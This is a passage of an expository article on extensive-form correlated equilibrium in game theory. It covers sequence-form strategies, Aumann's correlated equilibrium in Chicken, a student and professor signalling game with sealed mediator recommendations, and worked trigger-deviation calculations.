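# Extensive-form correlated equilibrium: definition, trigger deviations and approximate versions

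## Games with hidden information and Aumann's correlated equilibrium

An extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) is a solution concept for games in which players move in sequence and hide information from one another, as in poker or a sequential auction. A mediator draws a complete plan of play from a publicly known distribution and reveals each recommended move only when the player has to make it. The distribution is an EFCE if no player can gain by disobeying while everyone else obeys. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges defined the concept in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2008). They combined Harold Kuhn's 1953 formulation of the game tree with the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974 for games in which each player makes a single choice.

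### A small game tree

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree. Play starts at the root, and at each node one player picks a branch, until play reaches a leaf and every player receives a payoff. Some nodes belong to chance, a fictitious player that picks branches with fixed, known probabilities. Die rolls and card deals are examples of chance moves.

Players often do not know exactly where in the tree they are. An information set (infoset) is a set of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. Since players always know which actions are open to them, all nodes in one infoset have the same actions. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a two-player tree of the following shape:

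```
A (Player 1)
|-- 1 --> R (Player 2)
|         |-- left  --> B (Player 1): 3 or 4
|         |-- right --> C (Player 1): 5 or 6
|
|-- 2 --> S (Player 2)
          |-- left  --> D (Player 1): 7 or 8
          |-- right --> D (Player 1): 7 or 8
```

Player 1 opens at A with action 1 or action 2. Player 2 sees the opening and replies left or right, at R after action 1 and at S after action 2. After action 1, Player 1 sees the reply, so left takes her to B and right takes her to C. After action 2, she does not see the reply, so her infoset D contains two nodes, one for each reply. Infosets like D can also represent simultaneous moves. Player 2 at S and Player 1 at D could choose at the same time, since neither knows the other's choice.

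This tree has no chance node. If a coin flip, rather than Player 2, decided the move at R, R would be a chance node and the rest of the tree would stay the same.

Perfect recall means that no player forgets what they knew or did earlier. In the tree, all nodes in an infoset must follow the same earlier moves by the player who acts there. D satisfies this condition because both of its nodes come after Player 1's action 2. An infoset that merged B with D would violate it, since Player 1 would have to forget her opening move. The theory of the EFCE and all the definitions below assume perfect recall.

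### Strategies and sequences

A pure strategy assigns one action to every infoset of a player. Player 1 has four infosets with two actions each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 pure strategies. If she opens with action 2, she never reaches B or C, so strategies that differ only at those infosets lead to the same play, whatever Player 2 does. A reduced strategy names an action only at the infosets that are still reachable given the player's own earlier moves. Player 1 has six of these: 1-3-5, 1-3-6, 1-4-5, 1-4-6, 2-7 and 2-8. Player 2's reduced strategies are the same as his four pure strategies, because Player 1 determines whether he acts at R or at S and he needs a plan for both.

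A player can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure (or reduced) strategies. The player draws one plan before the game and follows it. A behaviour strategy is a separate distribution over actions at each infoset, and the player draws an action on arriving there. By Kuhn's theorem, under perfect recall each mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities over leaves against any opponents, and vice versa.

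A mixed strategy needs one number for each plan, and the number of plans can be huge. Behaviour strategies are compact, but they make expected payoffs awkward to handle, because the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of all the choices on the way to it. In the worked example in von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, one term of the expected payoff is 10 times four probabilities, two from each player. Maximising sums of such products is hard in general.

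The sequence form gets around this by changing the variables. A sequence is a player's own moves up to and including one action at one infoset, written (I, a) for action a at infoset I. Perfect recall guarantees that the pair (I, a) identifies all the earlier moves too. Player 1 has eight sequences, one for each numbered action, plus the empty sequence ∅ for having made no move yet. A sequence-form strategy q attaches to each sequence the product of the player's own probabilities along it. The entries have to satisfy the flow equations:

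q(∅) = 1

q(σ) = the sum of q(I, a) over all actions a at I, for every infoset I

Here σ is the player's last sequence before reaching I. The probability of a sequence equals the sum over its one-move extensions at each infoset that can come next, much as water in a pipe equals the water in the branches it feeds. Farina and colleagues compute one such vector for Player 1:

| Infoset | Probabilities at the infoset | Entries of q | Flow equation |
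|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on action 1, 0.5 on action 2 | q(1) = 0.50, q(2) = 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = q(∅) = 1 |
| B | 0.5 on action 3, 0.5 on action 4 | q(3) = 0.25, q(4) = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 = q(1) = 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 on action 5, 0.8 on action 6 | q(5) = 0.10, q(6) = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.40 = q(1) = 0.50 |
| D | 0 on action 7, 1 on action 8 | q(7) = 0, q(8) = 0.50 | 0 + 0.50 = q(2) = 0.50 |

The entry q(1) appears in two flow equations, so the entries for actions 3 to 6 add up to 1, although Player 1 opens with action 1 only half the time. This is correct because Player 2 decides whether play goes to B or to C, and q contains only Player 1's share of the probability. The probability that play ends at a leaf is the product of the players' entries and any chance probabilities on the path. For example, if Player 2 goes left at R with probability 0.6, play ends at the leaf after action 3 with probability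 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Dividing an action's entry by the entry for the same player's previous action gives the behaviour strategy, so at C, Player 1 chooses action 6 with probability q(6)/q(1) = 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

Different mixed strategies can have the same vector. Player 1 obtains the numbers in the table by playing 1-3-5 with probability 0.05, 1-3-6 with 0.20, 1-4-5 with 0.05, 1-4-6 with 0.20 and 2-8 with 0.50. She obtains the same numbers by playing 1-3-5 with probability 0.10, 1-3-6 with 0.15, 1-4-6 with 0.25 and 2-8 with 0.50. The second strategy correlates her choices at B and C, so that she never combines action 4 with action 5. This correlation does not affect the distribution of outcomes, because no play of the game passes through both infosets.

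When the other players' strategies are fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in q. The vectors that obey the flow equations form a convex polytope (a shape with flat sides), whose corners are the vectors with only zeros and ones, one for each reduced strategy. Linear programming can therefore be used, on a problem whose size grows in proportion to the tree. The lecture slides *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) compare the three representations by their obvious downsides and list "None" for the sequence form.

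### Equilibrium with and without a mediator

A Nash equilibrium consists of one mixed strategy for each player, with all players drawing independently, such that nobody can raise their own expected payoff by switching strategy alone. Write Uᵢ for player i's expected payoff, α for the mixed strategies of all players and α₋ᵢ for those of everyone except i. The condition is

Uᵢ(α) ≥ Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, α₋ᵢ) for every player i and every pure strategy σ′ᵢ.

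Checking pure strategies is enough, because the payoff from a mixed deviation is an average of payoffs from pure ones.

The game of Chicken makes a good test case. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. With the payoffs that Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses (Player 1's first), the game is:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 drives on |
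|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver swerves and the other drives on, for payoffs of (2, 7) or (7, 2). In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4⅔ and driving on earns 7 × 2/3 = 4⅔, so neither driver has a reason to change. Because the drivers randomise independently, they crash one time in nine.

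Aumann's idea was to drop the independence. A mediator draws a pair of strategies from a publicly known joint distribution p and privately tells each player their own part of it. Nobody has to obey. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if obeying is optimal for each player, given that the others obey. For every player i, every recommended strategy sᵢ and every alternative tᵢ, this requires

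Σ p(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and the sum runs over everything the mediator might have told the others, s₋ᵢ. The bracket is what player i gains by playing tᵢ in place of sᵢ. Dividing the whole sum by the probability that the mediator recommends sᵢ turns it into an expected gain conditional on that recommendation, and the division cannot change its sign.

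In Chicken, suppose the mediator puts probability 1/3 on each cell except the crash. If Player 1 hears "swerve", Player 2 is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "drive on", and the probability-weighted sum of Player 1's gains from disobeying is 1/3 × (7 − 6) + 1/3 × (0 − 2) = −1/3. If Player 1 hears "drive on", she knows that Player 2 heard "swerve", and the sum is 1/3 × (6 − 7) = −1/3. By symmetry, Player 2 can't gain by disobeying either, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. No lottery over the Nash equilibria can give both drivers that much, because their payoffs in any Nash equilibrium add up to at most 9⅓, compared with 10 here.

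The recommendations have to be private. If Player 1 could see that the mediator had told both drivers to swerve, she would drive on and collect 7. She obeys because she doesn't know what Player 2 was told, and this lets the mediator recommend the double swerve more often. Raising its probability to 1/2, with 1/4 on each of the cells where one driver swerves, brings the sum after "swerve" to exactly zero and each driver's payoff to 5.25. At any higher probability, at least one driver would gain by disobeying. Since all the conditions are linear in p, finding the best correlated equilibrium of a game given as a table is a linear program.

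Correlation has limits because the mediator cannot enforce its recommendations. Aumann takes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 0. If a coin flip decided which player defects and which cooperates, each would get 3 on average, more than from mutual cooperation. But the player assigned to cooperate can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium.

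Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a look back at Aumann's original article, describe a larger game from 1974 in which the gain is clearer. The game is Chicken with one extra action for each player. The extra actions remove the equilibria with unequal payoffs, leaving three Nash equilibria in which both players get 4, 4⅔ or about 2.43. The mediator's distribution from the Chicken example is still a correlated equilibrium and gives each player 5, more than any Nash equilibrium does.

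Aumann's 1974 version used a random device instead of a mediator. For example, the device picks A, B or C with equal probability, Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, Player 2 learns only whether it picked C, and each chooses an action based on what they learned. Any such arrangement is equivalent to one in which a mediator recommends actions, so the inequality above captures every correlated equilibrium. Adding the mediator's draw and recommendations to the original game gives the extended game, and a correlated equilibrium is a distribution for which it is a Nash equilibrium of the extended game for every player to follow their recommendations. Nash equilibria of the original game are a special case, because when the players' strategies are independent, a recommendation carries no information about the other players' actions and the inequality reduces to the Nash condition. Every finite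 game has a Nash equilibrium, so it also has a correlated equilibrium.

In 1987 Aumann also gave a reason to use the concept when there is no mediator. If the players start from the same prior beliefs about the state of the world, receive different private information, and always choose the action that maximises their expected payoff given that information, then their actions follow a correlated equilibrium distribution. The common prior is the demanding assumption. Forges and Ray report that when there is a mediator, a vast majority of subjects in laboratory experiments follow its recommendations, although it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons explains this.

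### Recommending whole strategies in a tree

Nothing in Aumann's definition requires a strategy to be a single move. A player's strategies in a tree are complete plans, and one can apply the definition to those plans as they stand. The result is the normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), which Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, call the most direct adaptation of correlated equilibrium to extensive-form games. The mediator draws one strategy for each player from a distribution μ and tells each player their whole strategy before the first move. Writing σᵢ for the recommended strategy, σ′ᵢ for any other strategy of player i, and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of the others, μ is an NFCE if

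Σ μ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) × [Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0

for every player i and every pair σᵢ, σ′ᵢ, with the sum again running over σ₋ᵢ. This is the inequality from Chicken with plans in place of single actions, and with Uᵢ averaging over any chance moves. The mediator can recommend reduced strategies without losing anything, since moves at infosets that an obedient player never reaches would only give that player extra information.

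In the example tree, the mediator might tell Player 1 "1-3-6". She then knows, while still at A, what she is supposed to do at B and what she is supposed to do at C. She can use all of it to guess at Player 2's plan before she makes her opening move. (In an EFCE she would hear only "1" at this stage.)

In this tree, Player 1 has six reduced strategies and Player 2 has four, so μ consists of 24 probabilities. It must satisfy 6 × 5 = 30 incentive inequalities for Player 1 and 4 × 3 = 12 for Player 2. These numbers grow quickly in larger trees because of parallel infosets, which are infosets that the player's own earlier moves do not distinguish. Suppose that chance deals a player one of k cards and the player looks at it, then bets or folds. The player has k infosets with two actions each. A strategy must specify an action for every card, so there are 2^k strategies. Using reduced strategies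 does not lower this number, because no earlier move by the player rules out any card.

| k | Sequences, with ∅ | Strategies | Incentive inequalities for this player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 240 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 | 1,047,552 |
| 13 | 27 | 8,192 | 67,100,672 |
| 20 | 41 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

Von Stengel cites a simplified poker game by Kuhn with 13 infosets and 8,192 pure strategies, the same number of strategies as in the row for k = 13. He also gives a family of trees with only a few moves at each node and no part that forms a separate, smaller game, where the number of reduced strategies still grows exponentially in roughly the square root of the number of nodes. The distribution μ is larger than any one player's list of strategies because it needs a probability for every combination of strategies across players. Two players with ten parallel infosets each have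 more than a million combinations.

For a single player facing fixed opponents, the sequence form removes this problem, since 41 numbers replace a million. It does not remove it for an NFCE, because the mediator recommends a whole strategy, a player might want to disobey any such recommendation, and separate distributions over each player's sequences don't show how the players' plans are correlated. Writing the game out as a table and solving Aumann's linear program therefore takes exponential time in general. Cheval, Horn and colleagues proved only in 2026, in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, that finding some NFCE is no harder than the problems in PPAD, the complexity class that also contains the search for a Nash equilibrium in a two-player table game.

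## Recommendations revealed one information set at a time

An EFCE draws complete strategies as an NFCE does, but each player sees a recommended move only when she reaches the infoset where she has to choose. Until then, she cannot use that recommendation to guess the other players' plans.

### The definition

Von Stengel and Forges, in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, add the mediator to the game in this order:

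1. Everyone knows a distribution μ over strategy profiles. A profile π consists of one pure strategy πᵢ for each player i.
2. Before anyone moves, the mediator draws a profile π from μ.
3. Play begins. When player i reaches an infoset I, she learns πᵢ(I), the move that her drawn strategy contains for I. She learns nothing else about π, and she may choose any action.
4. The distribution μ is an EFCE if it is a Nash equilibrium of this extended game for every player to follow every recommendation.

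Marchesi and Gatti (2020), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, write the extended game as a tree. Chance first picks π with probability μ(π), and a copy of the original game follows each pick. The players have more infosets than in the original game, because what a player knows at I now includes the advice she received on the way there. In the example tree, A splits into two infosets, depending on whether Player 1 has heard "1" or "2". B splits into four, since she may have heard either move at A before playing 1, and then either "3" or "4" at B. C and D also split into four each, so Player 1 has 14 infosets instead of 4.

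A pure strategy in the extended game is a rule for responding to advice. Write δᵢ for such a rule, and δᵢ(πᵢ) for the plan that player i ends up carrying out if the mediator has drawn πᵢ for her. Then μ is an EFCE if

Σ μ(π) × [Uᵢ(δᵢ(πᵢ), π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0

for every player i and every rule δᵢ, where the sum runs over all profiles π. One can write the NFCE condition in the same form. The difference lies in what the rule may depend on. In an NFCE, a player's action at I can depend on the whole of πᵢ. In an EFCE, it can depend only on the recommendations at I and at the infosets she passed through to get there.

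### A student and a professor

Von Stengel and Forges illustrate the definition with a signalling game, which Cheval and colleagues reuse with a job applicant and a company. A student is good or bad with probability 1/2 each, and only she knows which. She sends the professor one of two signals, X or Y, at no cost. The professor sees the signal but not the student's type, and accepts or refuses her. The payoffs, with the student's first, do not depend on the signal:

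| | Professor accepts | Professor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

The student has two information sets, G for when she is good and B for when she is bad. The professor also has two, one for each signal. If the signals carry no information, the professor expects 10 × 1/2 = 5 from accepting and 6 from refusing, so he refuses everyone and the payoffs are (0, 6). It's hard for the good student to set herself apart, because sending a signal doesn't directly change the payoffs and a bad student gains even more from acceptance, so she will copy any signal known to work for good students.

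The mediator gets around this by keeping the working signal secret from the bad student. He picks X or Y at random as the signal for the good type, and advises the professor to accept that signal and refuse the other. Separately, he picks X or Y at random as the advice for the bad type. This puts probability 1/4 on each of four profiles:

| Advice at G | Advice at B | Professor's advice at X | Professor's advice at Y |
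|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | accept | refuse |
| X | Y | accept | refuse |
| Y | X | refuse | accept |
| Y | Y | refuse | accept |

Since neither player moves more than once in any play of this game, it is enough to check each recommendation separately.

A good student knows that the professor will accept the signal she has just heard. Sending it gives her 4 and sending the other gives her 0, so she obeys.

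A bad student learns nothing from her recommendation about which signal the professor will accept. Whichever signal she sends, the professor accepts her with probability 1/2, so her expected payoff is 3. Switching signals would not change this payoff, so she has no incentive to disobey.

The professor does best to obey either recommendation. He reads "accept" in two cases. With probability 1/2 the student is good and sends the working signal, and with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 she is bad and happens to send it too. The probability that she is good, given that he reads "accept", is therefore (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so his expected payoff is 10 × 2/3 = 6⅔ from accepting and 6 from refusing. When he reads "refuse", the student must be bad, so he gets 6 from refusing and 0 from accepting.

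| What happens | Probability | Student's payoff | Professor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good student, accepted | 1/2 | 4 | 10 |
| Bad student, accepted | 1/4 | 6 | 0 |
| Bad student, refused | 1/4 | 0 | 6 |
| **Average** | | **3.5** | **6.5** |

Both players do better than the 0 and 6 they get when the professor refuses everyone.

The bad type's advice can be partly correlated with the good type's. Let q be the probability that the two differ. A bad student who hears X is accepted with probability 1 − q if she sends X and q if she sends Y, so she obeys only if q is at most 1/2. A professor who reads "accept" believes the student is good with probability 1/(2 − q), so accepting gives him an expected payoff of 10/(2 − q). This is at least the 6 he gets from refusing only if q is at least 1/3. Any q from 1/3 to 1/2 therefore gives an EFCE, with average payoffs of 5 − 3q for the student and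 5 + 3q for the professor. The professor does best when the advice is independent, at q = 1/2. At q = 1/3, the student gets 4 and the professor gets 6, the same as he would get by refusing everyone.

This outcome depends on keeping each recommendation sealed until the student reaches the information set it applies to. Under an NFCE, a bad student would know which signal the mediator had picked for the good type and would copy it, so no NFCE can achieve the outcome.

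### What the mediator cannot see

The mediator draws all the recommendations before chance or any player moves. Later moves determine which recommendations the players read but cannot change them. In the signalling game, the mediator never learns whether the student is good. He prepares one recommendation for G and one for B, and the student reads the one that applies to her.

A mediator who knew the student's type could do much more for the professor by recommending "accept" for every good student and "refuse" for every bad one. The professor would then get 8 on average and the student 2. No EFCE can match this, because a bad student who was always refused could gain by switching to a signal that the professor sometimes accepts. The mediator cannot ask the student for her type either. As Forges and Ray note, the mediator in an EFCE needs no input from any player. Mediators collect reports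 in a different concept, the communication equilibrium.

The mediator also does not watch the players' moves. If the student ignores her advice, the mediator cannot change what the professor will read. Any penalty for disobedience must be in the profile from the start, as advice at the information sets that disobedience leads to.

*Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) contrasts the sealed recommendations of the 2008 article with a later variant, in which the mediator generates advice during play and stops advising a player who deviates. If this mediator draws each new move from μ, conditional on the moves he has already recommended, the players receive the same advice with the same probabilities as they would from sealed recommendations. He has to know where the players are in the game, but this extra knowledge would matter only if he used it to depart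 from μ.

### Advice that nobody expects to read

A profile must specify moves even at information sets that no one reaches when everybody obeys. A player who considers disobeying has to work out how the others, who follow their own recommendations, would respond there.

A distribution can stop being an EFCE even if the mediator changes only advice that obedient players never see. In the first row of the table of profiles, both types of student hear X. An obedient student then never sends Y, so the professor never reads his advice for Y, which is "refuse". If the mediator changed that advice to "accept", and made the matching change in the last row, where both types hear Y, a bad student who hears X could send Y and be sure of acceptance. If the good type's advice was also X, the professor would accept Y because of the change, and if it was Y, he would accept Y anyway. The bad student would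 get 6 instead of 3, so the distribution would no longer be an EFCE.

A recommendation at an information set that is never reached doesn't have to be good for the player who would receive it. Suppose that Player 1 can end a game with payoffs (1, 1) or hand the move to Player 2, who chooses between (0, 0) and (2, 1). It is an EFCE for the mediator to always recommend that Player 1 end the game and that Player 2 choose (0, 0). Player 1 prefers 1 to 0, and Player 2 loses nothing by obeying because he never has to move. If Player 1 did hand over the move, Player 2 would get 0 by following the advice and 1 by ignoring it. The definition permits this because strategies in a Nash equilibrium are evaluated by their expected payoffs at the start of the game, where information sets reached with probability zero carry no weight.

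Marchesi and Gatti tighten the definition to exclude such threats. They require obedience to be a perfect equilibrium of the extended game, meaning it must be the limit of equilibria in which players take every action with at least some small minimum probability, as these minimums shrink to zero. Player 2 must then allow for the chance that Player 1 hands him the move by mistake, so he would no longer follow the advice to choose (0, 0). They show that this stricter kind of equilibrium always exists and is always an EFCE.

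### Why recommended moves are enough

The mediator could reveal other things at an information set besides a move, such as a colour, a number or a hint about what another player has heard. Limiting him to moves does not reduce the set of outcomes he can achieve. Forges and Ray call the corresponding result for games with a single move the canonical representation, and the same argument applies to game trees.

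Suppose that a device reveals arbitrary signals at the information sets, and that the players respond to them according to an equilibrium. A mediator can instead draw all the signals himself, work out which move each player would make in response at each information set, and reveal only that move there. If a player would have randomised after some signal, the mediator randomises for her. When everyone obeys, play is the same as before.

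The players now know less, since different signals may translate into the same move, so they have no new ways to gain. If a player could profit by disobeying the mediator's recommended moves, she could also have profited under the old device by translating her signals into moves and deviating from those moves in the same way. But the old arrangement was an equilibrium, so no profitable deviation exists.

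The equivalence applies only to outcomes. Forges and Ray mention Bach and Perea's result that, in games with a single move, players' beliefs after hearing their signals can differ between the original device and the version that recommends moves.

### Why a disobedient player hears nothing more

For the same reason, the mediator can leave out part of each strategy. A full strategy for Player 1 in the example tree might be 1-3-6-7, where 7 is the move at D. Play reaches D only if she opens with 2, so she never sees the recommendation for D if she obeys. It might be useful to her if she deviates, because the mediator could have correlated it with Player 2's reply at S, which she cannot see.

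Deleting the 7 leaves the reduced strategy 1-3-6. If Player 1 obeys, this changes nothing, because he never reaches D after hearing "1". Nothing changes for Player 2 either, even if he considers disobeying, because he assumes that Player 1 obeys. The deletion only takes information away from a disobedient Player 1, which cannot make disobedience more attractive. Any EFCE over full strategies therefore remains an EFCE, with the same outcomes, when the mediator switches to reduced strategies.

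The step also works in reverse. Starting from an EFCE over reduced strategies, the mediator can fill every blank at D with 7, whatever else he has drawn. Player 1 learns nothing from a constant message, so her incentives stay the same. The two versions of the definition therefore allow the same outcomes.

With reduced strategies, a player who disobeys gets no further advice. By perfect recall, every information set she reaches later follows an action the mediator did not recommend, and her reduced strategy has no moves for such information sets. The mediator doesn't have to notice that she disobeyed, because the strategy he drew for her already omits those moves. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) makes this rule part of its definition, under which the other players continue to receive recommendations.

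Reduced strategies also make the extended game smaller. Player 1 can now reach B in only three situations: she heard "1" and then "3", she heard "1" and then "4", or she heard "2", played 1 anyway and received no advice at B. C and D also have three versions each, so she has 11 infosets in the extended game rather than 14. Player 2 has four either way, because his reduced strategies are already complete.

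### Who keeps the envelopes shut

*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) describes a way to run an EFCE. The mediator puts each recommended move in a sealed envelope, and a player may open an envelope only on reaching the infoset it belongs to. Von Stengel and Forges suggest that cryptography could seal the envelopes. The 2019 paper cites a protocol by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) as an example of the techniques required. The protocol lets two players with limited computing power draw correlated recommendations by exchanging messages, without a mediator.

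In an EFCE, each piece of advice must be hidden from the other players and also from the player who will use it, until she reaches the information set where it applies. A bad student must not be able to open the envelope for G, so the lock has to depend on her actual type and not on what she reports, since she could lie. In an online card game, the program that deals the cards could release the advice for a hand together with the hand. If a player's information comes from a source that no trusted program can check, it is much less clear what would stop her from opening the wrong envelope.

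According to *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), one reason to prefer the NFCE in some systems is that its mediator hands out complete plans before play, and so doesn't need to conceal future recommendations or stay involved while the game runs. An EFCE mediator always has to do one or the other.

### An older meaning of the name

The idea of giving advice gradually predates the EFCE. Forges and Roger Myerson each developed it in 1986 for multistage games, in which play proceeds in periods, and in each period the players receive private information and then move simultaneously. Forges and Ray retell an example of Myerson's that shows what can be gained by waiting. Player 1 first chooses "out", which ends the game with 3 for each player, or "in", which leads to this game:

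| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a fair coin decides between top-right and bottom-left, and both players see the result only after Player 1 has gone in. Each player then has an expected payoff of 4.5, so Player 1 prefers going in to staying out, which gives her 3. After the toss, neither player gains by deviating from the selected pair. If Player 1 learned the result before her first move, she would stay out whenever it was top-right, because that pair gives her only 2. The coin can also be tossed in advance and the result sealed until the players reach their second-stage infosets. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so the outcome is also an EFCE in the 2008 sense.

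Forges's device sends each player a private message in every period. She called the device autonomous because its messages may depend on earlier messages but not on anything the players do or report. She used the name "extensive form correlated equilibrium" for the equilibria that such a device makes possible. *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, her 1988 article, uses the name in the same sense. In Myerson's communication equilibrium, the mediator also takes reports from the players.

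The name got its present meaning in a technical report by Forges and von Stengel (2002), *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees*. The report introduced an equilibrium in which players receive signals "locally" at information sets, partly for computational reasons, as the title suggests. Since the 2008 article, Forges and Ray have called the older concept the autonomous correlated equilibrium.

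The two meanings differ in the signalling game. An autonomous device doesn't receive the student's type as input, so its advice has to cover both possibilities, for example "X if good, Y if bad". A bad student then sees the good type's signal along with her own and copies it. The device can withhold advice meant for later periods, but not the advice a player would have received in the same period with different private information. The sealed envelopes of the EFCE hide that advice too.

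This extra secrecy may also explain why Forges and Ray write that the EFCE, to the best of their knowledge, "still lacks firm foundations", although they praise its properties for computation and learning. They do not elaborate, but they point out that the autonomous equilibrium needs no mediator if the players privately observe outside events as the game goes on. It is harder to think of outside events that would show a student one thing if she is good and another if she is bad, without anyone having reported her type.

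Economists still use the older meaning. Luo and Wolitzky (2026), in *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, study players who each hold one private signal about an unknown state of the world and learn more by watching one another's actions. Their "extensive-form correlated equilibrium" extends Forges's 1986 definition to games without a final period. The device can secretly select a random group of players to act on their signals, but it cannot see past actions or receive reports. They also strengthen Forges's definition by requiring a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's strategy must be optimal at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

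## Trigger deviations

Checking the definition of an EFCE directly takes a lot of work even in a small game. With reduced strategies, Player 1 in the example tree has 11 infosets in the extended game and two actions at each, so she has 2¹¹ = 2,048 pure rules for responding to advice. Twelve comparisons are enough to show that none of these rules is profitable. Each comparison is for a player who obeys until she receives a particular recommendation, then stops following recommendations.

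Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, introduced deviations of this kind. Dudík and Gordon (2012), in *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games*, call them causal deviations. Farina and colleagues describe them with a trigger agent, an imaginary player who takes over the role of player i. Three things define the agent: an infoset I, an action a at I, and a continuation strategy τ, which names a move at I and at the later infosets that its own moves leave reachable. She plays as follows:

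- She follows every recommendation until she reaches I and hears a.
- If that happens, she plays τ from I onward and ignores the mediator for the rest of the game.

The pair (I, a) is the trigger, and the whole plan is a trigger deviation. For example, with the trigger (B, 3) and the continuation "play 4", Player 1 follows the advice at A, C and D, and also at B if she hears "4". If she hears "3" at B, she plays 4 instead. With the trigger (A, 1) and the continuation 2-7, she plays 2 when she hears "1" at A, and then plays 7 at D whatever the mediator might have advised there.

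The continuation is fixed in advance, but it can specify different moves at different infosets, so the agent still reacts to what she sees in the game, though not to further advice. *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Farina and colleagues, 2020) also allows random continuations. Randomizing doesn't increase the most she can gain, for the same reason that checking pure deviations is enough in a Nash equilibrium.

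### The trigger gain

The trigger gain is the change in player i's expected payoff over the whole game when she switches from obedience to a trigger deviation while everyone else obeys. If the trigger does not occur, the two ways of playing lead to the same leaf, so only the cases in which it does occur matter. Farina and colleagues compare two sums over leaves, which amount to this:

trigger gain = Dev − Obey

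Dev = Σ uᵢ(z) × c(z) × μ(I, a, z) × τ(z), over all leaves z that come after I

Obey = Σ uᵢ(z) × c(z) × μ(z), over the leaves z that come after action a at I

The factors have the following meanings:

- uᵢ(z) is player i's payoff at the leaf z.
- c(z) is the product of the chance probabilities on the path to z.
- μ(I, a, z) is the probability that the mediator draws a profile in which player i's plan contains the sequence (I, a) and the other players' plans contain all their moves on the path to z.
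- τ(z) is 1 if the continuation makes all of player i's moves from I to z, and 0 otherwise. For a random continuation, it is the probability of making those moves.
- μ(z) is the probability that the mediator draws a profile in which everyone's plan, including player i's, leads to z.

Dev covers more leaves than Obey because the continuation can choose any action at I. The factor μ(I, a, z) leaves out what player i's plan prescribes after a, since she won't follow it, but keeps the correlation between her recommendations and the other players'. Hearing a at I can make some of the other players' plans more likely and others less likely, and μ(I, a, z) counts only the profiles in which she hears a. The formula therefore accounts for what she learns from the recommendation without computing a conditional probability.

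In the signalling game, consider the professor who sees signal X and reads "accept". His only alternative is to refuse, so τ(z) is 1 at the leaves where he refuses and 0 where he accepts. The leaves contribute the following amounts to his expected payoff:

| Leaf | Professor's payoff | Chance | Mediator's draw | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey: good student, X, accept | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
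| Obey: bad student, X, accept | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Dev: good student, X, refuse | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Dev: bad student, X, refuse | 6 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.75 |

Two of the mediator's four equally likely profiles advise the professor to accept X. The good student sends X in both, which have total probability 1/2, and the bad student sends X in only one, which has probability 1/4. Refusing yields 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 and obeying yields 2.5, so the trigger gain is −0.25.

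The same calculation for the other triggers gives this table. The triggers with X and Y swapped have the same values.

| Trigger | Probability that it occurs | Obey | Dev | Trigger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good student hears "X" | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad student hears "X" | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Professor sees X and reads "accept" | 3/8 | 2.5 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Professor sees X and reads "refuse" | 1/8 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |

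These numbers are smaller than the ones a player would calculate on hearing the advice, because each is multiplied by the probability that the trigger occurs. When the professor reads "accept" at X, he expects 6⅔ from accepting and 6 from refusing, so he loses ⅔ by disobeying. He reads "accept" at X with probability 3/8, so his expected loss before he reads the advice is 3/8 × ⅔ = 0.25.

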